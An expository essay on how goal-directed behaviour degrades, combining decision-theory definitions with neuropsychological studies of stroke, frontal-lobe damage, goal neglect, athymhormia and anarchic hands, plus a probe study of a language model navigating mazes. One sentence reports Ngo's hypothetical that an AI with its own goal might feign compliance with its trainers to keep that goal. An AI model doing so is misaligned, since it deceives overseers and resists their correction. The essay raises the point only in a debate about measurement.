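# How goal-directedness degrades in damaged or modified systems

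## What goal-directed behaviour is and which parts it depends on

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that a system selects because it brings about some outcome. People, other animals and some machines show it, and they can lose it through, for example, brain injury or rewiring. Neurologists have studied such losses in patients for more than a century, and AI researchers have begun to look for them in language models. "Losing a goal" is an imprecise description because a system can stop reaching an outcome for different reasons.

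In *The complexity of the relationship between neuropsychological deficits and impairment*, Bieńkiewicz, Brandi and colleagues (2015) asked 55 people recovering from a first stroke to make two cups of tea, one with milk and two sweeteners, the other with lemon and a sugar cube. Everything they needed was on the table, along with a jar of coffee as a distractor. An experimenter showed them a picture of the finished cups with the ingredients listed, so that memory or language problems would not affect the result. The researchers counted errors such as switching on an empty kettle, pouring coffee grounds into a cup instead of sugar, or picking up a tea bag and then pausing for a long time. Patients with damage on the left side of the brain averaged 2.35 errors, patients with right-sided damage 2.29, and healthy people of similar age 0.95.

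The two patient groups did about equally badly but made different kinds of mistakes. Patients with left-sided damage tended to get wrong what to use and how to use it, while those with right-sided damage tended to handle objects clumsily or in the wrong place. Errors in the order of the steps, which look most like losing track of the goal, did not differ reliably between patients and healthy people. Patients' performance at making tea also did not correlate with their performance at filing paper in a binder, which is hard to explain if the damage was to one general ability to carry out tasks.

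### What counts as pursuing a goal

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system selects its behaviour because that behaviour brings about some outcome, and changes it when the outcome or the route to it changes. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a similar property, that a goal combines with new knowledge about the world, as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that stretching helps. A desire may never affect behaviour, and a habit need not change in response to new knowledge. Experimenters test whether an animal's behaviour is goal-directed or habitual by making a reward worthless after the animal has learned to work for it (outcome devaluation).

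Two terms from decision theory make the idea more exact. A policy is the rule, explicit or learned, by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An ideal agent scores an action *a* by taking each outcome *o* it might lead to, multiplying the outcome's utility by its probability, and adding up the results:

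EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose an agent values tea at 10 and no tea at 0. Its electric kettle works with probability 0.9 and its old stove with probability 0.6, so the kettle has an expected value of 9, the stove has an expected value of 6, and the agent uses the kettle. If it learns that the kettle is broken, the kettle's expected value drops to 0 and the agent uses the stove. If it stops wanting tea, both values drop to 0 and it has no reason to use either. A second agent, whose whole policy is to switch on the kettle at seven, behaves identically before either change but keeps switching on the kettle in both cases.

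The numbers have no meaning on their own, since, as Abel and Ho note, multiplying every utility by the same positive constant or adding a constant to all of them leaves the preferences unchanged. They also recount a proof that describing goals with numbers has limits. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each experience, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For some ways of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, no reward that depends only on the current state will rank every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one.

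Goal-directedness is different from capability, which is what a system can do when a task calls for it. A bad chess player may be trying to win just as hard as a good one. Shimi, Campolo and Collman (2021), in *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, found that most writers require only enough competence for the goal to show. Writers also tend to assume that a more goal-directed system moves towards its goal more efficiently. That assumption is open to doubt, because AI researchers have proposed "quantilizers", which pick at random from the top few per cent of actions instead of taking the best one, and which might still achieve the goal.

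Coherence also differs from goal-directedness. A program that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A, an example from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, is perfectly consistent but isn't working towards any outcome. Goal-directedness also doesn't depend on whether the goal is good, so someone who carefully prepares poisoned tea is as goal-directed as a kind host.

### The parts that pursuit needs

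For the tea to get made, six things have to work.

1. A representation of the outcome. Something in the system has to stand for the finished cup, whether a detailed picture or a bare setting on a dial.
2. Goal maintenance. The goal has to stay active, and keep governing action, while the water boils and the phone rings.
3. A model of which actions lead to the outcome. Somebody who spoons coffee into the cup as sugar may want exactly the right drink.
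4. Selection and initiation. Knowing what comes next does not start the movement, and a person can stall with the tea bag in hand.
5. Feedback on progress. The system has to notice that the water is still cold.
6. Enough unity that the parts serve one outcome.

Feedback matters because some errors are recoverable. *The tool in the brain*, an earlier review of everyday action after stroke by Bieńkiewicz, Brandi and colleagues (2014), separated steps with a fixed order from steps without one. Pouring cold water on the tea bag ruins that attempt, but an error in the flexible part of the sequence may still be correctable. Therapists can also supply some of the missing feedback. In a randomised trial, *The efficacy of a task model approach to ADL rehabilitation*, therapists retrained stroke patients in tea making by monitoring their progress and telling them how accurately they had completed each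 subtask. At follow-up, patients made 25% fewer errors than before training. The trial compared this training with practice at stepping, so it cannot separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of repeatedly making tea.

The need for unity is less obvious. Parts that each work well can still combine into behaviour that serves no particular goal. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one, so it takes a path that bends one way. Another time it wants the big cheese and a small pink one, and the path bends the other way. If the two paths are averaged, the rat walks straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. Each path was the best one for its goal, but the average is bad for the combined goal of getting all three cheeses.

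The AI researcher Richard Ngo lists planning, judging plans by their outcomes, coherence and flexibility, which map fairly well onto the parts above. He also includes self-awareness and scale, meaning sensitivity to effects far away in space and time. Shimi and colleagues found nobody else who required self-awareness, and they found long horizons required almost only in writing on AI safety, where the concern is systems with long-term plans. A rat that turns left for cheese is pursuing a goal over a few seconds, so neither belongs among the minimum requirements.

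In a feedback loop, a system senses a variable, compares it with a reference value and acts to reduce the difference. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) credits the cyberneticians Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow with showing that goal-directedness can be a matter of this kind of structure, with no appeal to a mind. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 detects an error of 3 degrees and turns the heating on until the error is gone. If someone opens a window, the loop makes up for the lost heat, though nothing in it represents windows. The thermostat is goal-directed only to a low degree, because it has only one way to reduce the error. If the boiler breaks, it keeps signalling for heat indefinitely, whereas a cold person would look for a jumper.

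### How damage shows that parts are separate

A list of parts is only a proposal until someone shows that one part can fail without another. The usual evidence is a dissociation, in which damage impairs one function and spares another. In a double dissociation, different damage does the reverse. Bell and Halligan (2009), in *Cognitive Neurology*, describe cases in which what patients report doesn't match what they do. People with blindsight deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, but when pressed to guess, they can point to a target there more often than chance. Some people with amnesia improve at a test with practice but don't remember taking it.

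*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) uses the classic example, which concerns memory, to explain the reasoning behind double dissociations. After surgeons removed parts of both medial temporal lobes from a patient known as HM, he could still repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the dominant theory of the 1960s, which held that everything enters long-term memory through short-term memory. On that theory, HM had lost only the later stage. But the theory could not explain a patient described later, KF, who after a head injury could recall only the first of two digits yet learned new material normally.

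HM's case alone would not have settled much, because a harder task can fail first under any damage. The psychologist Karl Lashley found that destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, no matter where, seriously disturbed its habit of running a complex maze, while rats that had lost as much as 50% ran a simpler maze as before. A single dissociation like this shows only that the failed task needs something the spared task does not need, *or needs less of*. It does not show that rats have separate brain systems for complex and simple mazes.

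A double dissociation deals with that problem convincingly only if the patients' scores cross over, with patient A outscoring patient B on one task and B outscoring A on the other. Comparing each patient's own two scores is not enough. Suppose A, with light damage, scores 100 on the first task and 80 on the second, while B, with heavy damage, scores 5 and 20. A does better on the first task than on the second, and B does the opposite, but there is no crossover because A outscores B on both. Damage to a single system could produce all four scores if performance on the first task holds up under light damage and then collapses, while performance on the second declines steadily.

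Even a double dissociation does not prove that two abilities depend on separate systems. Two people with blind spots in different parts of the visual field will show one, yet it makes little sense to say that each part of the field has its own system. Chater argues in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* that two tasks can doubly dissociate even when the mechanisms behind them overlap almost completely. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) draws on older work with artificial neural networks to argue that distributed systems can also produce double dissociations without having separable components. Davies accepts that double dissociations are not proof but denies that this makes them much less useful as evidence. On this view, dissociations support a theory as evidence does elsewhere in science, by making it a better explanation than its rivals.

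Carrying out a plan for twenty minutes is harder than saying what the plan is. If a patient or a program can state a plan but not carry it out, that is a single dissociation, and the difference in difficulty alone could explain it. Before ruling out that explanation, it seems fair to require either the reverse case, in which a patient or program can carry out a plan but not state it, or a comparison in which the two tasks are equally difficult.

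### Behaviour or internal structure

All this assumes there is a fact about whether a system is pursuing a goal, but researchers disagree about what kind of fact it is.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, and the design stance uses what the system's parts are for. The intentional stance treats the system as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. Dennett held that a system, even a thermostat, really has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance predicts it well, regardless of what goes on inside it.

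The stance of explaining behaviour by goals is too easy to apply. Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximises *some* utility function, namely one that gives 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. Defenders answer that an explanation by goals must be simpler than the mechanical one or predict better. Shimi and colleagues report that Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation for toy environments. It gave sensible results, classifying something that ran in circles as a device and something that headed straight for one zone as an agent. How to measure simplicity outside toy environments remains an open question.

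Ngo and others look at a system's internal structure, checking whether it represents possible plans and compares them by their outcomes. In the discussion of the review, Ngo argued that watching behaviour cannot be enough, since an AI with a goal of its own might act as its trainers wish in order to keep that goal. The reply was that "behaviour" also includes behaviour nobody has observed yet. Much of the disagreement depends on this definition. If behaviour means everything a system would do in every possible situation, then its internal structure is just good evidence about its behaviour. But nobody has that complete record. A Go program that searches through possible games and a network that picks moves without searching may play alike on most boards, and knowing which is which helps to predict their moves on boards that nobody has tried.

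Examining a system's internals can also show which part failed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, move through grid mazes to a goal square. They trained a classifier to read the model's map of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. The model seems to have been heading for the goal with a bad map in those cases. Someone observing only the moves would have scored this as weak pursuit of the goal. The 57.9% figure needs caution because some matches are luck, given only four possible moves, and the classifier labelled only about 70% of squares correctly. Altering the internal activity at a single layer did not change what the model did, so the evidence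 linking the map to the moves is still only correlational.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reject both positions. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Neither its movements nor a classifier trained on labelled examples can determine which of these is its goal without further assumptions. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. This is a serious problem for identifying a system's goal, but less serious for detecting damage, because researchers can choose one description of the goal in advance and apply it before and after the damage. Whether they find that anything was lost may still depend on which description they choose.

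Suppose an injury leaves a man able to make tea only by routine. He makes a perfect cup every morning until somebody moves the kettle, and then he reaches for the empty shelf where it used to be. On a behavioural view that counts every situation he might face, he became less goal-directed on the day of the injury, but only moving the kettle could reveal it, so the remedy is more varied tests. On a structural view, someone who knew what to look for could have found the loss inside him from the start. His ordinary performance would have been misleading on either view. Davies notes that patients can regain normal scores by using other, intact abilities, and Bell and Halligan note that patients with different pathologies can get the same score on a test by approaching it in remarkably different ways.

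## Patients who state the task correctly and fail to do it

*An experimental analysis of the behavioral disturbance produced by a left frontal arachnoidal endothelioma* (Luria, Pribram and Homskaya, 1964) describes a 43-year-old office worker with a large tumour pressing on her frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead. She could close her eyes, raise her hand or point to her nose when the examiners asked her to. But when they asked her to shake hands three times, she didn't stop after the third. When they asked what she was supposed to do, she answered "Shake hands 3 times" and kept shaking. When they told her to hold out a finger and then make a fist, she held out the finger again and again.

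*The central executive component of working memory*, by Baddeley, Duncan and Emslie, describes similar patients seen by the Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria, some of whom had agreed to raise a hand whenever a light came on. When it did, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" but not try to raise it. Baddeley described another patient who was given scissors and string and told not to cut yet. He started cutting at once, and kept cutting while agreeing that he wasn't supposed to. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber called this a dissociation between knowing and doing.

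Bedside observations like these are hard to interpret. The Moscow patient echoed much of what the examiners said and repeated her own earlier answers. After correctly giving "white" as the opposite of "black", she gave it again as the opposite of "high". Her correct statement of the instruction may have been partly an echo. The tumour had also left her with a grip she could not easily release. Other patients made the error only occasionally, so nobody could measure how common it was or what made it worse.

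### The letter-monitoring task

In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) gave the name "goal neglect" to disregarding a task requirement that one has understood. They studied it with a task that produces the error often enough to be counted. Baddeley, Duncan and Emslie's earlier report to the US Air Force describes the procedure, in which each trial takes less than seven seconds.

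1. The words WATCH LEFT or WATCH RIGHT appear on a screen.
2. Ten pairs of characters flash up side by side, one pair every 0.4 seconds. The participant reads aloud any letters on the watched side and ignores numbers.
3. A plus or minus sign flashes up for a fifth of a second. Plus means "watch the right side from now on" and minus means "watch the left".
4. Three more pairs follow, and the last two of them are letters.

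Suppose the instruction is WATCH RIGHT and the first letter pairs are XE, BC, HA, LQ and TM. The participant should say E, C, A, Q, M. If a minus sign then appears, followed by NF and RY, the participant should change sides and say N, R. Someone who neglects the sign says F, Y.

On half the trials the sign calls for no change of side, so a person who ignores it still gets those trials right. To allow for this, the researchers scored the trials in groups of four, two with a change of side and two without, and a participant passed a group only by getting at least one of each kind right. Five of seven patients whose head injuries lay mainly in the frontal lobes failed all three groups in the first 12 trials, as did 15 of 90 healthy adults. *Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure* (Biondo, 2017) reports that frontal patients performed about as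 well as healthy people until the sign appeared. They then mostly stayed on the original side, without hesitating or trying to correct themselves.

The researchers tried to rule out forgetting. After a practice trial, they asked each participant what to do on seeing a plus and a minus, and they repeated the rule and the practice until the participant answered correctly. They left a paper labeled PLUS on the right of the table and one labeled MINUS on the left. When they asked again after the first 12 trials, all 15 of the healthy adults who had failed stated the rule correctly. Biondo reports that the frontal patients also remembered the instructions before the task and at the end.

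The best evidence that these people were not simply too slow to change sides comes from prompting. Of the 15 healthy adults who had failed, 7 began to follow the sign after repeating the rule, and in some cases also answering questions about each trial, although the letters came no more slowly than before. In another group of 41 people in their sixties, everyone could do the task by the end, when the experimenters pointed out every mistake. This evidence comes from healthy people, however. Baddeley and colleagues give results from only the first 12 trials for the seven patients, so it is less certain that each patient could have followed the sign.

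Neglect also sets in early. Of the healthy adults who failed the first group of trials, 47% passed the second, but only 6% of those who failed both passed the third. Immediately after the prompting, 40% of those still failing passed. *The Central Executive Component of Working Memory* (Baddeley, Duncan and Emslie, 1992), a follow-up with the same title, adds that a single correct response was enough to end the neglect. Neglect therefore looks more like a requirement that never gained control of behaviour than a goal that fades over time.

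Neglect may also happen in other ways. Biondo examined when errors occurred in this task and a related one. Biondo concluded that early errors mostly came from a failure to set the task up, while later errors were consistent with a failure to keep watching for the signal. People made more errors, and more of them late, when they had practised for a long time and the critical event was rare.

### Rules that nobody has to use

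People may fail to act on a requirement because they have too much to do at once. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes a 2008 experiment in which Duncan and colleagues separated how much people had to do from how much instruction they had been given.

Participants saw pairs of digits, each pair surrounded by two coloured shapes. If the shapes matched in colour only, or in form only, they had to press a key on the side of the larger digit. If the shapes matched in both respects or in neither, they had to do nothing. Half the participants also learned and practised a rule for digits without shapes: add them and say the total. Before the main experiment, the researchers told this half that digits without shapes would not appear, and none did, so everyone performed the same task. Those who had learned the unused rule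 were much more likely to neglect one of the other rules, typically by pressing a key when the shapes matched in both respects. Many of them could still state the rule they were breaking.

Duncan and colleagues explained this by proposing that people build a "task model" from their instructions, a kind of working memory for rules. The task model has limited capacity, and when it fills up, some rules are represented too weakly to affect behaviour. A brain-imaging study, *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, gives this some support. Participants missed more targets when given four rules than when given two, although only one rule applied at any moment. Activity in the frontal and parietal regions the researchers monitored was also weaker with four rules.

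Bhandari and Duncan's own experiments changed the explanation. They gave 32 adults tasks that each had two separate halves, such as one about vehicles and one about books. In the simple version of the vehicle half, participants had to touch the box containing a lower-case letter, or the dot under that box if one appeared. The complex version added rules for choosing which of four panels to look at first. These extra rules made participants more likely to neglect the dot rule, but adding rules to the other half of the task made no difference.

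So how well a person follows a rule depends on whether they have kept it separate from other rules, including ones not in use, rather than on the total number of rules. In the 2008 experiment, both sets of rules were about pairs of digits on the same screen, which may be why the unused set made people worse at following the other.

The order of instructions may matter too. Baddeley and colleagues added a second job to the letter task, pressing a key whenever a dot appeared above or below the letters. Participants who heard about the dots first missed an average of 3.17 dots in the first 12 trials, compared with 6.61 for those who heard about them last. All participants could state the rule afterwards. The groups were small, and order had no effect on neglect of the plus and minus signs, so this result needs repeating.

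### Errands with no signal

In the letter task, something on the screen marks the moment to act, but many everyday intentions have no such signal. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, studied three people with injuries involving the front of the frontal lobes, using two tests that required them to organise several simple jobs for themselves over 15 to 30 minutes. In the Six Elements Test, the person has six pieces of desk work and too little time to finish them, so the sensible course is to do some of each. In the Multiple Errands Test, the person goes to a shopping street with a list of things to buy and find out, and some rules to follow.

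All three patients had severe difficulty with both tests, and typically spent too long on one job. Yet all three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also scored well on various other tests meant to detect frontal damage. A clinician who relied on the standard tests could have declared those two largely recovered.

Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation as explanations. The errors also suggest that motivation was not the problem, since people who had lost interest would be more likely to give up than to work too long at one of the jobs. But a person can remember an intention, and report it when asked, without it coming to mind at the right moment. Shallice and Burgess attributed the patients' failures to this kind of lapse, in which they could not reactivate an intention after a delay when nothing in front of them signalled it. This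 differs from neglect in the letter task, where the signal is present and people fail to act on it from the first few trials.

### One control function or several

John Duncan proposes that frontal damage causes this failure by impairing a single general control function, the same one that intelligence tests measure in healthy people. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, or general intelligence. The best single measures of it are tests of fluid intelligence, which ask people to solve unfamiliar problems, such as finding the shape that completes a pattern.

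Goal neglect is closely related to scores on tests of fluid intelligence. In the letter task, healthy adults who scored more than one standard deviation below average on one such test, Cattell's Culture Fair, almost always neglected the sign, and those more than one standard deviation above average never did, though few people were at either extreme. Among the people in their sixties, neglect correlated 0.54 with errors on the Culture Fair test and only 0.05 with vocabulary. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Schramm and colleagues, 2012) found that fluid intelligence was more strongly related to people's ability to apply new task rules than to several ordinary measures of working memory.

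Many frontal patients, including Shallice and Burgess's three, do well on intelligence tests, which is an obvious objection to Duncan's account. He replies that these are the wrong kind of test. The widely used Wechsler scale (WAIS) averages many short tests, each of which may depend only slightly on *g*. Baddeley and colleagues tested three patients with major frontal damage and obvious behavioural problems. The patients' IQs were 126, 130 and 128 on the Wechsler scale, but 87, 109 and 99 on the Culture Fair test. The researchers chose them for their high Wechsler scores, which would produce some gap by itself, but probably not an average of 30 points.

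The seven patients who did the letter task fit Duncan's account less well. The two who passed had Culture Fair scores of 96 and 94. Four of the five who failed scored between 76 and 91, as he would predict, but the fifth scored 97, the highest in the group.

Tim Shallice, Donald Stuss and Michael Alexander argue instead that the frontal lobes carry out several control processes, which different injuries disrupt separately. In *Multiple effects of prefrontal lesions on task-switching* (2008), Shallice, Stuss and colleagues tested 41 patients with damage in known frontal areas and 38 healthy people. A red circle appeared in one of four panes of a window, and a cue told participants to report either its vertical position (upper or lower half) or its horizontal position (left or right half). The question stayed the same throughout some blocks of trials and kept changing in others.

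Patients with damage high on the inner surface of the frontal lobes were slow in general, and they were the only patient group that lost extra time whenever the question changed. Patients with damage low on the inner surface had the largest increase in errors when the question kept changing. Patients with damage to part of the left outer surface made many errors early on, as if they were slow to learn the task. Of the three patterns, this one looks most like goal neglect, which also arises while people are setting up a new task.

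One group was worse on speed and another on accuracy, which is close to the crossed pattern that makes a double dissociation convincing. But people can trade speed for accuracy, so a single impairment might make a cautious patient slow and a hasty one inaccurate. It would take further evidence to show that the site of the damage doesn't simply alter how cautious people are.

Other lesion studies also find that the location of the damage matters. *Hierarchical Cognitive Control Deficits Following Damage to the Human Frontal Lobe* (Badre, Hoffman and colleagues) compared 12 frontal patients with 24 healthy people and found that damage further forward impaired more abstract decisions, while damage further back impaired more concrete ones. Biondo describes a card-sorting study by Stuss and colleagues in which patients with left frontal damage had most trouble working out the sorting rule for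 themselves, while those with right frontal damage had most trouble when the experimenters told them the rule and they only had to keep to it. Duncan's side replies that few studies have replicated such differences between left and right.

One way to decide between the two views is to adjust patients' scores for fluid intelligence and see whether any impairment remains. Roca, Manes and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, report that in their earlier work no impairment remained on some classic frontal tests, including card sorting and verbal fluency (listing as many words of a given kind as possible). *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* contradicts this for verbal fluency. After the adjustment, frontal patients still did clearly worse than healthy people, and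 patients with left-sided damage still did worse than those with right-sided damage. Before the adjustment, the fluency deficit was nearly three times as large as the deficit in fluid intelligence, which is hard to explain if poor fluency is only a symptom of reduced fluid intelligence.

The evidence seems to favour one widely shared function alongside some more specialised ones. The review *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* discusses a proposal that the shared function is the ability to keep goals active and use them to guide other mental processes. If this is right, Duncan is probably correct about goal neglect in particular, and Shallice and Stuss are correct that frontal damage can have other effects too.

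### What was lost and what survived

Three of the six parts that goal pursuit needs were largely intact in the people who neglected the plus and minus signs. They could say what the task required, and they knew which action each sign called for. Their behaviour also remained unified, since they read out letters and ignored numbers throughout and showed no sign of pursuing a rival goal.

They failed at selection, because a requirement they knew about did not determine what they did next. Feedback also failed, because participants had just seen the sign and could hear which letters they were reading out, but did not use the mismatch to correct themselves. Biondo notes that healthy participants are often surprised and embarrassed when they recall the neglected rule at the end. For healthy people, at least, an experimenter could make up for both failures by pointing out the errors.

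Shallice and Burgess's patients had trouble maintaining goals. They could start a job and carry it on, but the intention to move to the next one did not come back to mind in time for them to act on it. A timer might help them by giving the signal to switch that they lacked.

The Moscow patient had lost more than either group. Neither repeating the instruction nor having her say it aloud helped her. She could tap back a rhythm that an examiner tapped out, but only if it was the only one she had to copy.

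## Patients who do not start actions, and hands that act against their owner's intention

The people who neglected part of the letter task kept working at the rest of it, but other brain injuries leave people who can do what others ask and do almost nothing otherwise. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning and still had energy for gardening, reading and good food. Small strokes on both sides of his brain ended this within a few weeks. He ate only on principle and taught occasionally, out of routine. In seven years of follow-up, he never started a conversation with his neurologist. He sat motionless until the first question, then gave a brief, sensible answer. When asked what he had been thinking about while he waited, he always said he had been thinking about nothing.

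Neurologists have several names for such conditions. *Abulia* usually means a reduction in initiative, speech and interest. Some neurologists treat it as a mild form of *akinetic mutism*, in which a patient is awake but hardly moves or speaks. The professor's condition, in which people still act if somebody prompts them, is called *auto-activation deficit*, *athymhormia* or *loss of psychic self-activation*. It typically follows damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain that help start and select movements.

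A 19-year-old woman developed the condition after carbon monoxide poisoning. One morning her parents left her on a bench in a village square in Corsica to rest before going home, and after sunset she was still sitting in the same place. On another day she got badly sunburnt because the shade of her beach umbrella moved and she did not follow it. Someone trying to stay comfortable would have moved with the shade. Yet the neurologist Ali-Chérif and colleagues, who reported her case, found that such patients always performed an action correctly if prompted strongly enough to start. They tended to stop once the prompting stopped.

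Depression does not explain the professor's inertia well. He never seemed sad, anxious or bored. His memory was intact and his general intelligence was high, but he did very badly on a card-sorting test, failing to find the first rule in 50 trials. The test requires people to come up with guesses, so the inertia may also have caused this failure.

### Instructions and money

*Disconnecting force from money* (2008) tested the idea that patients with auto-activation deficit have lost the process that turns an expected reward into activity. Participants squeezed a hand grip in two tasks. In one, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, they could win part of a varying sum of money, depending on how hard they squeezed. The study compared 13 patients with auto-activation deficit to 13 unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes the signalling chemical dopamine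 in the basal ganglia and often causes apathy.

Both groups adjusted their force to the instructions, but only the Parkinson's patients adjusted it to the money. The other group's skin conductance (a measure of sweating that reflects emotional response) reacted to the money about as much as the Parkinson's patients' did. They seem to have valued the larger sums more, but this did not affect how much force they used. Weakness or failure to understand the task would also have affected their response to the instructions.

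We learn less from the experiment about why these patients do not start actions. *Premovement activity in the mesocortical system links peak force but not initiation* (2023) found that the prospect of more money made healthy people start a squeeze sooner and squeeze harder. But the two effects were only weakly correlated from trial to trial, and they were associated with activity in different neural systems, so a person might lose one and keep the other. Squeezing a grip in a laboratory is also very different from getting up from a bench without being asked.

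A drug might strengthen the link between reward and action if that link is weak rather than absent. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes one patient with profound apathy after damage to both sides of the basal ganglia. The patient was insensitive to reward on two eye-movement tests of decision-making. Levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, partly restored the sensitivity. A drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors restored more of it, and the patient also became less apathetic in daily life.

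Levodopa did nothing for another patient, LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose circulation collapsed after a heroin overdose. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, report that his doctors raised the dose to 750 mg a day and then stopped the drug, but LD improved anyway. Three years after the overdose he was choosing films to watch and going shopping regularly, and his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75% since the assessment at 15 months. The drug may have failed because his injuries were in a somewhat different place, mainly the putamen. Because a patient can improve without the drug, as LD did, one patient's improvement during treatment is weak evidence that the treatment worked. The evidence is stronger in the case that Adam and colleagues describe, because the two drugs had different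 effects and the patient's results on the reward tests changed along with the apathy.

### Why the drive to act disappears

The French neurologist Laplane, who described some of the first cases, proposed that the basal ganglia supply the frontal cortex with a general level of activation. Consistent with this, some of his patients had moderately reduced blood flow in the frontal cortex. But a scan of a retired police officer, who had become inert much as the professor had, showed no significant change in frontal blood flow.

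*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* proposes a more specific fault, in a loop of connections that runs from the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, through parts of the basal ganglia and the thalamus and back. On this account, the loop converts the emotional value of a thing into action towards it, so damage anywhere along the loop should produce the same inertia, provided that it interrupts both sides. As the account predicts, one patient who had a stroke in the right caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, became inert only after a second stroke several years later, in the white matter of the left frontal lobe. But in another series, 15 of 25 patients had abulia after caudate strokes, and some of them had damage on only one side, which does not fit the account as well. One-sided damage may cause only a temporary loss.

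The way patients recover also suggests that drive is separate from other mental abilities. A 58-year-old travelling salesman became inert after two small strokes in the thalamus. His memory and abstract reasoning recovered over the following year, but he still sat in an armchair all day unless somebody urged him to move. LD, by contrast, regained much of his drive but still did badly on tests of planning and flexible thinking. The two cases come close to a double dissociation, but the men did not take the same set of tests, so their scores cannot be compared to confirm it.

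Riveros and colleagues think that lower parts of the basal ganglia matter more for motivation and upper parts more for cognition. Besides LD, they cite one patient with damage to the lower part of the globus pallidus who lost only drive, and another with damage to the upper part who had only the cognitive problems. The division is not clear-cut, though. A third patient, with damage to the lower part on both sides, developed what looked like severe depression, with guilt and hopelessness, unlike the professor's blank indifference.

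### Hands that act on their own

Unlike inert patients, who do not start actions of their own, some people perform organised actions that they did not intend. In *The anarchic hand*, Della Sala (2005) recalls a dinner with a patient, Mrs GP, whose left hand picked up some leftover fish bones and put them in her mouth, to her dismay. A little later, the same hand grabbed the ice cream her brother was licking. She tried to intervene with her other hand, and in the struggle the ice cream fell on the floor.

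People with an *anarchic hand* know that the hand is theirs but say they cannot control it. *Alien hand*, in the strict sense, is the feeling that the hand belongs to somebody else. Many papers use "alien" for both, which makes the papers hard to compare.

One patient, MA, gripped an examiner's fingers with his anarchic hand and could not let go, however hard he tried. When the examiner ordered him to let go, he did so at once. Pacherie (2007), in *The anarchic hand syndrome and utilization behavior*, takes this as a sign that such patients rely too heavily on their surroundings, including what other people say. Like the professor, MA could do on command what he could not do on his own, but unlike the professor, he had an intention and was struggling to carry it out.

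In *utilization behaviour*, patients use whatever objects are in front of them, correctly but at the wrong time. The French neurologist François Lhermitte, who introduced the term, placed a pair of glasses in front of a patient, who put them on. Lhermitte then set out a second pair and a third, and the patient ended up wearing all three. Patients with utilization behaviour do not complain of losing control. One of Della Sala's patients noticed an apple and a knife on a desk during a test, then peeled the apple and ate it, although he knew that it belonged to the examiner and that he had only just eaten. When the examiner asked why, he answered, "Because it is here."

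A patient who sees a doctor set out an object may reasonably take this as a request to use it, and some of Lhermitte's patients gave this explanation. In 1989 Tim Shallice and colleagues therefore distinguished induced use, which the examiner prompts, from incidental use, which occurs while the patient is supposed to be doing something else. The man with the apple showed incidental use, because he was in the middle of a test and nobody had drawn his attention to the food.

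Pacherie says that both anarchic hand movements and utilization behaviour appear goal-directed, because the movements suit the object and succeed. The case for calling them goal-directed is weaker if such behaviour has to depend on its outcome. Putting on a third pair of glasses, for example, does not improve eyesight. The man with the apple sensibly peeled it before eating it, but the sight of the apple seems to have mattered more than any wish to eat it. In this respect his behaviour resembles a habit, and outcome devaluation would test more directly whether it is one.

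### Disconnected halves or a lost balance

For many years, researchers blamed anarchic hand on damage to the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The right half controls the left hand, but in right-handed people the areas that plan skilled actions are mainly in the left half. Cutting the bundle would leave the left hand without guidance from those areas, so a right-handed person could develop an anarchic hand only on the left. But Della Sala points out that some right-handed patients have developed one on the right, and that other patients have developed one after parietal damage that spared the corpus callosum.

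Della Sala attributes the anarchic hand to a lost balance between two systems for triggering movement. The supplementary motor area, on the inner surface of each frontal lobe, is more involved when a person acts on an internal intention. The premotor cortex, on the outer surface, is more involved when something in the environment triggers the action. In one experiment, monkeys pressed the same sequence of buttons either from memory or by following lights. Cells in the supplementary motor area were more active when the monkeys worked from memory, and cells in the premotor cortex were most active when they followed the lights. If damage silences the supplementary motor area on one side, nearby objects can trigger movements of the opposite hand that the person does not intend. Della Sala and colleagues reviewed 39 cases and found that most patients had damage to the inner frontal surface on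 the side opposite the anarchic hand.

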